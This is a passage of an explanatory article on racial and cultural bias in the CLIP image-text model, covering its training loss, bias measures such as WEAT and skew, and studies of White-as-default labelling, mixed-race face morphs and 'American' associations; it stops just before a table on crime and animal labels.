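# Racial and cultural bias in CLIP, and the methods for removing it

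## How CLIP matches images with text, and how its bias is measured

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network converts images into vectors, and the other converts text into vectors in the same space, so that the vectors for a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" are close together. This lets a user search a collection of pictures, or sort it into categories, by typing ordinary words, without training a model on examples of each category. Engineers have since built CLIP into search tools, image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and the filters that select web images for newer datasets.

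OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The training used no labels for race, religion or nationality, but the pictures and captions contained information about all three, and the model learned to associate social groups with other ideas, such as crime, good character or being American. Researchers call these unwanted associations bias. Debiasing is any change to the data, the model or its vectors meant to weaken them. How biased a model appears depends a good deal on the measure used.

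### Two encoders and one space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has two encoders, one for images and one for text. An encoder is a network that turns its input into a vector, called an embedding. For images, the team tried both an older convolutional design (ResNet) and the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into small square patches and processes them as a sequence. ViT-B/32 is a "base" Vision Transformer with patches 32 pixels wide, and ViT-L/14 is a "large" one with patches 14 pixels wide. The text encoder is also a transformer. A final linear step gives the image and text embeddings the same length, which is 512 numbers for ViT-B/32 and 768 for ViT-L/14.

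CLIP then divides each embedding by its length, so that every embedding has length 1 and only its direction matters. The dot product of an image embedding *v* and a text embedding *e* therefore equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training works on batches of *N* image-caption pairs; for CLIP, *N* was 32,768. Pairing every image in the batch with every caption gives a grid of *N* × *N* cosines, about a billion of them, of which only the *N* on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

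$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(v_i,e_j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(v_j,e_i)/\tau}}\right]
$$

The left-hand term is small when image *i* is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The right-hand term is small when caption *i* is closer to its own image than to the other images, which is why the loss is called symmetric. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, which multiplies each cosine by about 14, and let training adjust it. They capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable above that.

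This formula has no term for race. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) argues that because the updates depend only on which images and captions occur together in a batch, whatever the model learns about social groups must come from the text. If captions beside photographs of one group mention crime more often than captions beside photographs of another, moving the first group's images towards words for crime lowers the loss.

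### From similarities to labels and search results

Zero-shot classification means labelling images with no training for the task. The user writes a text for each candidate label, CLIP embeds the texts and the image, and the label with the highest cosine wins. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies each cosine by the scale *s* = 1/τ and applies a softmax:

$$
P(c \mid \text{image}) = \frac{e^{\,s\cos(v,e_c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\,s\cos(v,e_{c'})}}
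$$

Suppose a portrait has a cosine of 0.28 with "a photo of a doctor" and 0.26 with "a photo of a nurse". The difference is tiny on a range from −1 to 1, but CLIP multiplies both cosines by a scale of about 100. The scores become 28 and 26, the odds are *e*² ≈ 7.4 to 1, and CLIP gives "doctor" a probability of about 88%. (At the scale used at the start of training, the probability would have been 57%.) If the cosine for "nurse" were 0.03 higher, CLIP would choose "nurse" instead, with a probability of 73%. Most work on bias in CLIP is about shifts of this size, a few hundredths, which can change the label.

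CLIP's results also depend on how the labels are worded. Radford and colleagues found that putting each label into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, by 1.3 percentage points over the bare word. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5 points. Bare words work less well partly because they can be ambiguous, as with "boxer", which names both a breed of dog and a kind of athlete. The choice of labels matters more for bias, because the probabilities always add up to one over the user's list. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) notes that any developer can define a class and the model will return some result for it. If the only labels are "a thief" and "a liar", CLIP will still rank one of them highest for a portrait.

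In text-to-image retrieval, the user types a query, CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the query and every image in a collection, and the system shows the *k* images with the highest values. The system doesn't need a softmax because only the order of the images matters.

Classification compares the scores of different texts for one image, while retrieval compares the scores of different images for one text, so a model can look biased in one and fair in the other. If one group's photographs score 0.01 higher against every text, they rise in every search, but their labels stay the same because the scores of all the candidate labels rise equally. If a word scores slightly too high against all faces, it is chosen as a label too often, but search rankings don't change. A debiasing method that works for classification may therefore do nothing for retrieval.

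OpenAI's original models are now a small part of a large family. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public CLIP-style models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, nearly everything in the open collection OpenCLIP. Of these, 85 pair a text encoder with a Vision Transformer much as CLIP does, and 26 belong to Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 lines, which replace the softmax loss with one that scores each image-text pair separately. The training sets include OpenAI's private 400 million pairs, the public web collections LAION-400M and LAION-2B, and Google's WebLI, with 10 billion pairs in 109 languages. These counts don't show how much each model is used. Researchers still use OpenAI's 2021 release. For example, *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian,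 Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results on that release's ViT-L/14.

### Harm, and the trouble with racial categories

In their *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) define representational harm as the unfavourable representation of a social group, the failure to recognise it, or the neglect of its needs. A photo application that tags Black people as "gorillas" does representational harm even if nobody loses money or a job over it. Allocational harm is the uneven distribution of resources or opportunities, such as loans, jobs or school places. Representational harm can lead to allocational harm. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) give the example of a recruiter who comes to favour the group that dominates the search results for an occupation, and of an applicant who gives up after seeing no face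 like their own in those results. But they did not test for allocational harm, and the standard measures cannot detect it because they score only labels, rankings and distances between embeddings.

To compare racial groups, researchers first have to sort people by race, which is difficult because race is a fluid social category without universally agreed boundaries, as Lee and colleagues point out. Computer-vision studies have used anywhere from two to seven races. Some researchers use skin tone instead, measured on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale (devised to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light) or the ten-step Monk scale. Skin tone is easier to define, but it is not a substitute for race. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) computed the skin colour of the faces in their collection and found that it could not distinguish East Asian from White faces.

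Most image datasets record perceived race, meaning the race that an annotator or a classifier assigns from appearance. It can differ from the race a person identifies with, and annotators often disagree. FairFace, perhaps the dataset used most often in audits of CLIP, contains 108,501 photographs of faces, most of them from the photo site Flickr, in seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the categories of the US Census, treated Latino as a race that can be judged from the face, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples, so tests on FairFace cannot measure bias against those two groups. Three crowd workers judged each face, and the label stood if two of them agreed. If all three differed, the face went to three more workers. If those disagreed too, the researchers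 discarded it, so the benchmark lacks the faces that people find hardest to classify.

Some later papers describe FairFace incorrectly. Al Sahili and colleagues say its race labels are self-identified, and Berg and colleagues say its faces are computer-generated. Both descriptions contradict Kärkkäinen and Joo's own account of the dataset. The mistake about labels matters because it presents a stranger's guess about a person's race as that person's own statement.

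The Chicago Face Database records self-identified race. According to *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), it consists of 597 standardised portraits of consenting Black, White, Latino and Asian participants against a white background. Its labels are more reliable than those of other datasets, but it is smaller and less varied. PATA (Protected Attribute Tag Association) contains 4,934 pictures of people in 24 kinds of scene, such as offices and laboratories. It has labels for gender and five ethno-racial groups, and sets of positive and negative captions. FACET has full-body photographs of people in varied surroundings and many class labels, so researchers can check both how accurately and how evenly CLIP labels people. UTKFace, an older set of about 20,000 faces, labels people as White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others".

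### Association tests

An association test measures bias in the embeddings themselves, without running a classification or a search. It is based on the Implicit Association Test in psychology, which measures how quickly people pair groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted it to word vectors as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

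Studies of CLIP often use the single-category version, SC-WEAT. Take the embedding *w* of one text, say "a photo of a friendly person", and two equally large sets of image embeddings, *A* and *B*, each showing one group. Let *m*_A and *m*_B be the average cosine similarity between *w* and the images in each set. The effect size is

$$
d = \frac{m_A - m_B}{\sigma_w}
$$

The numerator is the difference in average similarity. The denominator is the standard deviation of the similarities across all the images, so *d* expresses the difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A permutation test measures significance by repeatedly reshuffling the images into two new sets of equal size and recording how often the difference between them is bigger than the difference in the real grouping. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*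 (Hausladen et al., 2024) uses this version because the full test needs pairs of opposites, and nobody had confirmed that words people treat as opposites behave as opposites in CLIP's space.

The full test has two target sets, *X* and *Y*, and two attribute sets, *A* and *B*. Each target *w* gets a score *s*, the difference of means in the numerator above. With a bar for the average score of a target set, and σ for the standard deviation of the scores over all the targets together, the effect size is

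$$
d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}
$$

In an example from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), the targets are images of Islam and of Christianity, and the attributes are pleasant and unpleasant words.

Effect sizes can make a small difference in similarity look large. If one group's images have an average similarity of 0.243 with some text and another group's average 0.237, with a standard deviation of 0.012, then *d* is 0.5, a "medium" bias, although the gap is only 0.006. Whether an image's label changes depends on how close the competing labels' scores are, which *d* doesn't measure. Lee and colleagues call measures on the embeddings intrinsic and measures on task results extrinsic, and they report that researchers disagree about how much intrinsic bias leads to bias in task results.

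The test is also unreliable. Berg and colleagues applied the two-target version to CLIP for gender and got opposite signs on FairFace and UTKFace. On each dataset, small changes to the wording of the prompts could turn a positive score negative. A measure with such an unstable sign is of little use for checking whether a bias has been removed, so they switched to the ranking measures. They suspected that the test works poorly on whole sentences because it was designed for single words.

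Cosines reflect meaning reliably only if embeddings spread out roughly evenly in all directions, but in many models they cluster in a narrow cone. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for this by rescaling the space until it varied equally in every direction, then repeated ten standard tests on seven text models. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and effect sizes moved both up and down. That figure can't be applied to CLIP, which also embeds images, but CLIP's versions of the test raise the same concern because they use the same cosines.

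### Skew, and the reference share behind it

Ranking measures look at what a user would see. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed the best-known set for LinkedIn's search for job candidates, and Berg and colleagues brought it to CLIP. For a group *g* and the top *k* results,

$$
\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln\frac{\text{share of } g \text{ in the top } k}{\text{reference share of } g}
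$$

A skew of zero means that the group has its reference share of the results, a positive skew means that it has more, and a negative skew means that it has less. In Geyik and colleagues' example, men make up 40% of the qualified candidates and 20 of the top 100 results, so their skew is ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. (The −0.3 printed in the paper is the base-ten logarithm.) Women make up 60% of the candidates and 80 of the results, so their skew is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. MaxSkew@k is the largest skew of any group, here 0.29, and MinSkew@k is the smallest, here −0.69.

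The highest possible MaxSkew rises with the number of groups. With equal reference shares, it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for two groups and ln 7 ≈ 1.95 for seven. Berg and colleagues measured 0.549 for race and 0.233 for gender with CLIP's ViT-B/16 on FairFace, and concluded that racial bias was more than twice as large. These scores mean that in a typical search, the most over-represented race had about 1.7 times its reference share and the over-represented gender about 1.3 times. As a fraction of the highest possible score, however, race comes to roughly 28% and gender to 34%, so which bias ranks as larger depends on whether the scores are adjusted for the number of groups.

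Both Skew and MaxSkew depend on the choice of *k*. Geyik and colleagues therefore add a measure that covers the whole list, normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL):

$$
\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(D_i \,\|\, D_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad Z=\sum_i \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}
$$

Here *D*ᵢ is the mix of groups in the top *i* results, *D*_ref is the reference mix, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are. Earlier cut-offs count more, with cut-off 3 weighted half as much as cut-off 1. The score has no sign, so it cannot show which group has the advantage. It also cannot reach zero in practice, because a list of one result always contains only one group.

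Al Sahili and colleagues use the name "Max Skew" for something else. They take the proportion *p* of each group's images that receive some label, and compute the relative gap between two groups:

$$
S_{A,B} = \max\left(\left|\frac{p_A-p_B}{p_B}\right|,\ \left|\frac{p_B-p_A}{p_A}\right|\right)
$$

If 12% of one group's portraits get the label "criminal" and 8% of another's do, the gap is 0.04/0.08 = 0.50, so the first group gets the label 50% more often. The score for race is the average over all pairs of groups. This formula compares two groups with each other instead of with an outside reference, takes no logarithm, and has no upper limit. One reported score for race is 5.28. Read as a log ratio, that would put a group at almost 200 times its reference share, but a group whose reference share is one in seven can reach at most seven times that share. "MaxSkew" scores from different papers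 therefore can't be compared until the reader has checked which formula each paper used.

Every skew score also depends on what share is considered right. Geyik and colleagues suggest basing it on the make-up of a baseline population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment. Suppose 80% of the pictures in a collection show White people, and so do 80 of the top 100 results for "doctor". Measured against the collection, the skew is zero. Measured against an even split between White and non-White people, it is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. Lian and colleagues use both kinds of reference in the same paper, comparing retrieval results with the shares in the collection and generated images with an even split. The relative gap doesn't require a target share, but it assumes that both groups should receive the label equally often. Few would object to that assumption for the label "criminal" on a portrait,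 but an even split between men and women would be wrong for "19th century dockworker", a query Berg and colleagues give as an example. They call the choice of share normative and dependent on context.

### Harm rates, error gaps and usefulness

A ratio between groups conceals how often the harmful label occurs at all. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore report a harm rate alongside their skew, the share of all images that receive the label, whatever group they show:

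$$
h = \frac{\text{images with the harmful label}}{\text{all images}}
$$

Invented figures for two equal-sized groups show how the measures can give different results. The log ratio here compares each group's share of the harmful labels with an even split.

| Labelled "criminal", group A | Group B | Relative gap | Log ratio | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
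| 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.2% |
| 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 | 12% |

The bottom row shows a problem with the skew score. A method that changed the results from those in the top row to those in the bottom row would get a perfect score by labeling more people as criminals.

None of these measures requires a correct answer, which is just as well, since no face has a correct answer to "criminal". Where one exists, as with hair colour or a visible occupation, researchers can compare errors. The true positive rate is the share of images of class *k* that CLIP labels as *k*. The criterion called equality of opportunity, which Lee and colleagues set out, requires that rate to be the same for every group. Writing *p*ₖ(*g*) for the rate in group *g*, Lian and colleagues summarise the violations in two ways:

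$$
\Delta^{\text{Avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{g,g'}\left|p_k(g)-p_k(g')\right|, \qquad
\Delta^{\text{Max}} = \max_k\ \operatorname{mean}_{g,g'}\left|p_k(g)-p_k(g')\right|
$$

The average version takes the widest gap between groups in each class and averages it over the *K* classes. The maximum version averages the gaps between pairs of groups within each class and reports the worst class. On FACET, with perceived gender as the attribute, Lian and colleagues found that CLIP's ViT-L/14 had an average gap of 8.9 percentage points, but a gap of 49.8 points in the worst class. Sarridis and colleagues instead use worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of class and group where it performs worst.

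All of the gaps have a cheap solution. A model that returned the same similarity for every image and every text would favour no group, and it would be worthless. Papers on debiasing therefore report some measure of usefulness as well, most often accuracy on ImageNet or Recall@K. For Recall@K, researchers take captions whose true image they know and count how often that image appears among the first *K* results:

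$$
\text{Recall@}K = \frac{\text{captions whose own image is in the top } K}{\text{all captions}}
$$

Lian and colleagues measured a Recall@5 for ViT-L/14, before any debiasing, of 91.0% on Flickr30K, a set of captioned everyday photographs, and 83.8% on COCO, which is similar but larger. Recall@5 cannot be measured on FairFace, because its faces have labels for race, gender and age but no captions. Researchers who test fairness on FairFace therefore have to measure usefulness on other pictures. The alternative is to measure both on captioned photographs, as Lian and colleagues did, but they had labels for perceived gender and skin tone and none for race.

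## White as the default: racial labels, mixed-race faces and "American"

In the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford and colleagues used the model to classify FairFace photographs by race. Zero-shot CLIP gave the White label to only 58.3% of the faces that annotators had labelled White, while its accuracy on the other six groups combined was 91.3%. In 2022, Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington published three studies relevant to this gap, one of them with the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji. They argue that CLIP treats White as the default, as simply "a person", and applies other racial labels to faces that depart from it.

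### The missing White labels

CLIP's 91.3% accuracy on non-White faces probably counts any non-White label as correct. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, take it to mean that 91.3% of these faces received the label of their own group. But Radford and colleagues pooled the six groups as "Non-White", and they note that FairFace's own classifier, with which they compared CLIP, has only the classes White and Non-White. Exact matches at that rate would also be surprising. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their FairFace-trained classifier on three sets of photographs, it recognised on average only 37.6% of Southeast Asian faces and 24.7% of Latino faces. If any non-White label did count as correct, CLIP gave a non-White label to about 42% of White faces and the White label to about 9% of the others. That imbalance is still large, but the figures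 don't show that CLIP can tell the six groups apart.

The errors arise when text labels replace a trained classifier, not in the image encoder. Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, using FairFace's labels, and it scored 93.4% on White faces and 92.8% on the rest, so the features contain the information needed to separate the groups.

Results from a test with different labels are consistent with this. *VariFace* (2024) reports that CLIP correctly labelled 97.1% of the "Caucasian" faces in RFW, a collection of 48,000 images in four groups (Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African). That test didn't use FairFace's label "White", and it had no Latino or Middle Eastern label that CLIP could wrongly give to a White face. The photographs were also different, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the labels.

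Newer models that answer in text have similar trouble with FairFace. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), four models identified between 49% and 80% of White faces as White in tightly cropped photographs. The most common wrong answer was "East Asian" for three of the models and "Indian" for the fourth. The 2021 result is evidently not specific to one old model, although these are not CLIP-style models and a low score on White faces isn't enough to establish that they have a default group.

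### Morphing one face into another

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan suspected that CLIP had learned hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status parent's group. In the United States it took the form of the "one-drop rule", under which any Black ancestry made a person Black. The rule helped to expand slavery and later to enforce segregation. Hypodescent still influences how people classify faces. In 2011 Arnold Ho and colleagues showed people series of faces that changed gradually from Black or Asian to White, and viewers tended to classify the intermediate faces by their minority ancestry.

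Wolfe and colleagues adapted that experiment for CLIP. They used neutral-expression photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers stated their own race. For each series of images, they paired an Asian, Black or Latino volunteer with a White volunteer of the same gender and found a vector for each face from which the image generator StyleGAN2-ADA could reproduce it. They then divided the difference between the two vectors into 20 equal steps and generated a face at every point, which gave 21 images. The team made 1,000 series for each of six pairings, or 126,000 images, and used CLIP's ViT-B/32 to compare every image with texts such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person".

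The table gives the percentage of faces at each step that scored higher with the minority label than with the White label.

| Minority share of the face | 75% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian-White women | 98.6 | 92.9 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 52.7 |
| Latina-White women | 92.2 | 81.5 | 75.8 | 71.4 | 50.3 |
| Black-White women | 97.6 | 79.7 | 69.7 | 58.2 | 18.6 |
| Black-White men | 96.5 | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 10.8 |
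| Asian-White men | 84.4 | 55.3 | 47.2 | 40.1 | 11.1 |
| Latino-White men | 77.4 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 19.9 |

The effect is large for women, but there is hardly any for men. A woman's face that was three-quarters White and one-quarter Asian still got the Asian label slightly more than half of the time. The result for Black-White men is 3.8 points above an even split. The sampling error would be about 1.6 points if the 1,000 series were independent, but they reuse the same few hundred volunteers, so the true uncertainty is larger. Asian-White and Latino-White men got the White label slightly more often than the minority label. Wolfe and colleagues count four of the six pairings as evidence of hypodescent, but only the three female ones are clear.

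With only two labels, each face also had to be matched to one or the other. When the team added "multiracial", "biracial" and "mixed race" for the Black-White male series, the intermediate faces were on average closest to "mixed race". But the scores for these labels were highest near the Black end and fell towards the White end, much as the score for "Black" did, rather than peaking in the middle.

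### A rule about ancestry, or a misplaced threshold

The similarity scores behind these percentages suggest that "White" works as a fallback label, which a face gets when its score for the minority label drops below a nearly fixed level. As a face changes from Black to White, its similarity to "a photo of a Black person" falls steadily, while its similarity to "a photo of a White person" barely changes. Across all the images in a series, the standard deviation of the score was 0.007 to 0.010 for the White label and 0.013 to 0.028 for the minority labels.

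Where that happens need not have anything to do with ancestry. Let *m* be the minority share of a face, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the White label's score stays at *w* and that the minority label's score rises in a straight line, *a* + *bm*. The two labels tie at

$$
m^{*} = \frac{w-a}{b}
$$

In an invented but realistic example, *w* is 0.27 and the score for "Asian" rises from 0.24 at the White end to 0.32 at the Asian end. The labels tie at *m* = 0.03/0.08, or 37.5%, so a face halfway between the two gets the Asian label, which looks like hypodescent. Subtracting a constant offset of 0.01 from every image's score for "Asian" would move the tie to 50%, and the effect would vanish. An offset of 0.02 would move the tie to 62.5%, and the halfway face would get the White label.

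Several findings fit an offset better than a learned rule. A rule of hypodescent should favour the minority label in every pairing, but two of the six favour the other label. In Ho's experiments, the effect was stronger for Black ancestry than for Asian ancestry, and stronger for men than for women. In CLIP, it was stronger for women, and among women it was weakest for the Black-White group. The linear classifier's success on FairFace also suggests that the image features separate the groups but the boundary between them is badly placed.

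A constant offset can't be the whole explanation, though. The text "a photo of an Asian person" was the same for men and women, so an offset in that text would move the tie equally for both. But the tie was just above 50% for men and below 25% for women. Wolfe and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that CLIP may be more sensitive to women's features because captions describe women's looks more often, or that the training data contains too few women of colour.

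The image generator may also affect the results. A face at the 50% step is halfway between two vectors in StyleGAN2-ADA, but it may not look halfway to a person. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge that a generator trained mostly on White faces could lighten skin or draw other groups less well. They had experts inspect several thousand images and judged the series good enough for measuring bias. If the generator did lighten the faces, the true effect would be larger than reported. But it could also preserve some features through more steps of the morph in women's faces than in men's, which would produce a gender gap that CLIP didn't cause. Human ratings of the same morphed faces would have given a fairer midpoint.

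These results all come from one model, ViT-B/32, and one style of prompt. ViT-B/32 was a sensible choice in 2022, when it accounted for more than 98% of CLIP downloads from the widely used Transformers library, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the morphing test on OpenCLIP, SigLIP or any other recent CLIP-style model. The evidence that the White label's score stays flat is much stronger than the evidence that CLIP applies a one-drop rule, since the flat score appeared in all six pairings and no constant offset could produce it.

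### Who is just "a person"

If "White" is a fallback, its scores should resemble those of a text that doesn't mention race. In the morphed series, a face's similarity to "a photo of a White person" correlated with its similarity to "a photo of a person" at 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the minority labels. The "person" label's score also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.008. Adding "White" to the text therefore changes which faces match it much less than adding "Black" or "Asian" does.

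Linguists call a word unmarked if it covers the general case, like "lion", and marked if it names the exception, like "lioness". Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, looked for the same asymmetry in CLIP's labels. They gave ViT-B/32 the 86,744 training images of FairFace and eight texts, one for each of the seven races and "a photo of a person". They counted a face as unmarked if "a photo of a person" scored highest. That happened for 47.9% of White faces, just under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5.0% or less of the faces in each of the other five groups. For East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces, it was below 1.5%.

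The 47.9% is about what one would expect if CLIP gave "White person" and "person" almost the same score for every White face, so that either could rank first. It does not mean that CLIP usually leaves White people without a racial label. For a Black or East Asian face, the racial label scores higher than both. The gap widened when the researchers combined race with gender. At every age, CLIP left at least 40% of White men without a racial label, compared with less than 15% of Black women.

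*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* includes an independent check with the same ViT-B/32. For each face, it compares the score for "a photo of a person" with the score for the label of the face's own group. It uses FairFace, UTKFace and CausalFace, whose generated faces vary in one trait at a time. The neutral text scored higher for 54.1%, 32.6% and 51.2% of the White faces respectively, but for only about 4% or less of the Black and Asian faces in each set. The asymmetry therefore appears in all three sets, although its size depends on the faces.

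In the same study, the CausalFace faces most similar to "a photo of a person" were those of Asian women, and the least similar were those of Black men. White is the default when CLIP compares several texts with one face, because the word "White" adds so little, but White faces aren't the closest to "person" when CLIP compares several faces with one text. A search for "a person" in that collection would tend to favour Asian women.

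Wolfe and Caliskan also measured the average cosine similarity between all pairs of images within each group. White faces had the lowest average (0.573), followed by Latino (0.589), Middle Eastern (0.594), Black (0.604), East Asian and Southeast Asian (both 0.623), and Indian faces (0.626). The researchers take this to mean that CLIP gives more weight to race when it embeds people who aren't White. That is plausible, but the averages alone can't rule out that the White photographs in FairFace are simply more varied in setting, age or quality.

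### The Black label and unpleasant words

Wolfe and colleagues also used the morphed faces to test whether CLIP's racial labels are related to its general associations with good and bad. They scored each face with an association test that used 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "grief" and "disaster". To validate the score, they applied it to 900 pictures that people had already rated for pleasantness, and found a correlation of 0.77 with those ratings.

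Among the 21,000 Black-White male images, faces more similar to the Black label were also closer to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.48. For women, the correlation was 0.41. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity to the Black label accounts for about 23% of the variation in unpleasantness among the men and 17% among the women. Wolfe and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 for men, but it was calculated from the averages at the 21 steps, which removes nearly all the differences between individual faces. It shows that the average trend is smooth, but it is a poor guide to any one person's photograph.

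The pattern does not hold for all minorities. For Latino-White faces the correlation was close to zero (0.01 for men and 0.05 for women). For Asian-White faces it was negative (−0.43 for men and −0.22 for women), so faces that matched "Asian" more strongly were closer to pleasant words. Wolfe and colleagues connect this with the "model minority" stereotype of Asian Americans, but note that it needs further work. A correlation can't establish that the racial label causes the association with unpleasant words. Skin gets lighter along the Black-White series, and CLIP may associate darker pictures of any kind with unpleasant things.

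### Who counts as American

The third study, *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022), moves from racial labels to national identity. It follows 2005 work by the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji, who found that Americans who endorsed racial equality still linked "American" with White faces more readily than with Asian ones. The 2022 paper examines CLIP and two other models: SLIP, which adds a second training task on images alone, and BLIP, which can also write captions and answer questions. All the faces came from the Chicago Face Database, whose participants were all recruited in the United States.

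Four association tests compared White volunteers with volunteers from each of the other groups. The first test contrasted words such as "we" and "ours" with words such as "they" and "theirs". The other three used one sentence each. The table gives CLIP's effect sizes, where a positive number means a closer link with White faces.

| Text | White vs Asian | White vs Black | White vs Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
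| "We" words over "they" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Someone who is patriotic | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| An immigrant to America | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| Treats all races equally | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |

All three models, including CLIP, associate Asian and Latino faces with immigration far more strongly than White faces. The results for in-group words are less consistent. CLIP shows no difference between White and Black faces, and SLIP links "we" more closely with Latino faces than with White ones. The large effects in the bottom row may have little to do with fairness, because the sentence contains the word "races". If captions mention race mainly beside pictures of people who aren't White, any sentence about race will lie closer to their faces. In SLIP, the effect on this test had the opposite sign for Asian and Black faces.

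Wolfe and Caliskan also ranked a balanced set of 432 faces, 108 from each group, by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" each state, and kept the top 108. The racial mix of CLIP's results followed the 2019 census closely, with an *R*² of 0.74. They report that the models return too many Black and Asian faces compared with the census, and take this as a sign that the models reflect attitudes as well as population. But a quarter of the pool was Asian and a quarter Black, so even a random ranking would exceed the census share in most states. For CLIP, the number of Black faces returned for a state correlated slightly more strongly with the average implicit bias of its White residents (0.64) than with its Black population (0.60). With about fifty states, that difference is too small to mean much.

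When asked "Is this person an American?", BLIP answered yes for 96.7% of White volunteers, 68.5% of Black, 61.1% of Latino and 2.8% of Asian volunteers. When asked what state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53.2% of the Asian volunteers. Its answers were also inconsistent, since it answered California or New York for about 91% of the Latino volunteers but answered that only 61.1% were American. BLIP was trained partly on LAION-400M, whose makers used CLIP to filter the images, but it is a different model, so its answers are not evidence of what CLIP would do.

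BLIP's captions repeat the pattern from the markedness study. They never mentioned the race of a White volunteer, but they mentioned race for 13% to 37% of Asian volunteers and 2% to 18% of Black volunteers, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the wording. The captions that mentioned race usually labeled Black volunteers "African American", but always labeled Asian volunteers "Asian" and never "Asian American".

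Later systems show traces of the same pattern. *VisBias* (2025) lists the words that distinguish descriptions of one group from descriptions of others in six systems, including GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. "Asian" is on the list for Asian people in four of the six, though not in GPT-4o. None of the systems has "white" on its list for White people.

Wolfe and Caliskan tested image generation with VQGAN, a generator that CLIP can steer. At each step, CLIP measures how closely the picture matches a text, and the program changes the picture to improve the match. The researchers started from each volunteer's photograph, used the text "an American person", and measured the brightness of a patch of forehead. After 80 steps, the patch was 35% brighter on average for Black volunteers. Its brightness peaked at 20.4% above the original for Latino volunteers, 15.7% for White volunteers and 13%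 for Asian volunteers. Later steps added flags, bald eagles and long blonde hair.

The blonde hair is hard to explain without a link between "American" and White. The brightness figures are weaker evidence, because White volunteers' skin lightened too, and by more than Asian volunteers' skin did. The generator may brighten every face, and isolating the effect of "American" would require a comparison with a neutral text such as "a person". But even a neutral text has a default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Sourojit Ghosh and Caliskan in which Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men.

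## Crime, animal and character labels applied to faces

In 2021 OpenAI tested how CLIP labels photographs of faces when the possible labels include insults. The team gave the ViT-L/14 model 10,000 FairFace photographs and 21 labels, and the model had to assign one label to each face. Fourteen of the labels paired one of FairFace's seven races with one of two genders. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the percentages from *Evaluating CLIP*.

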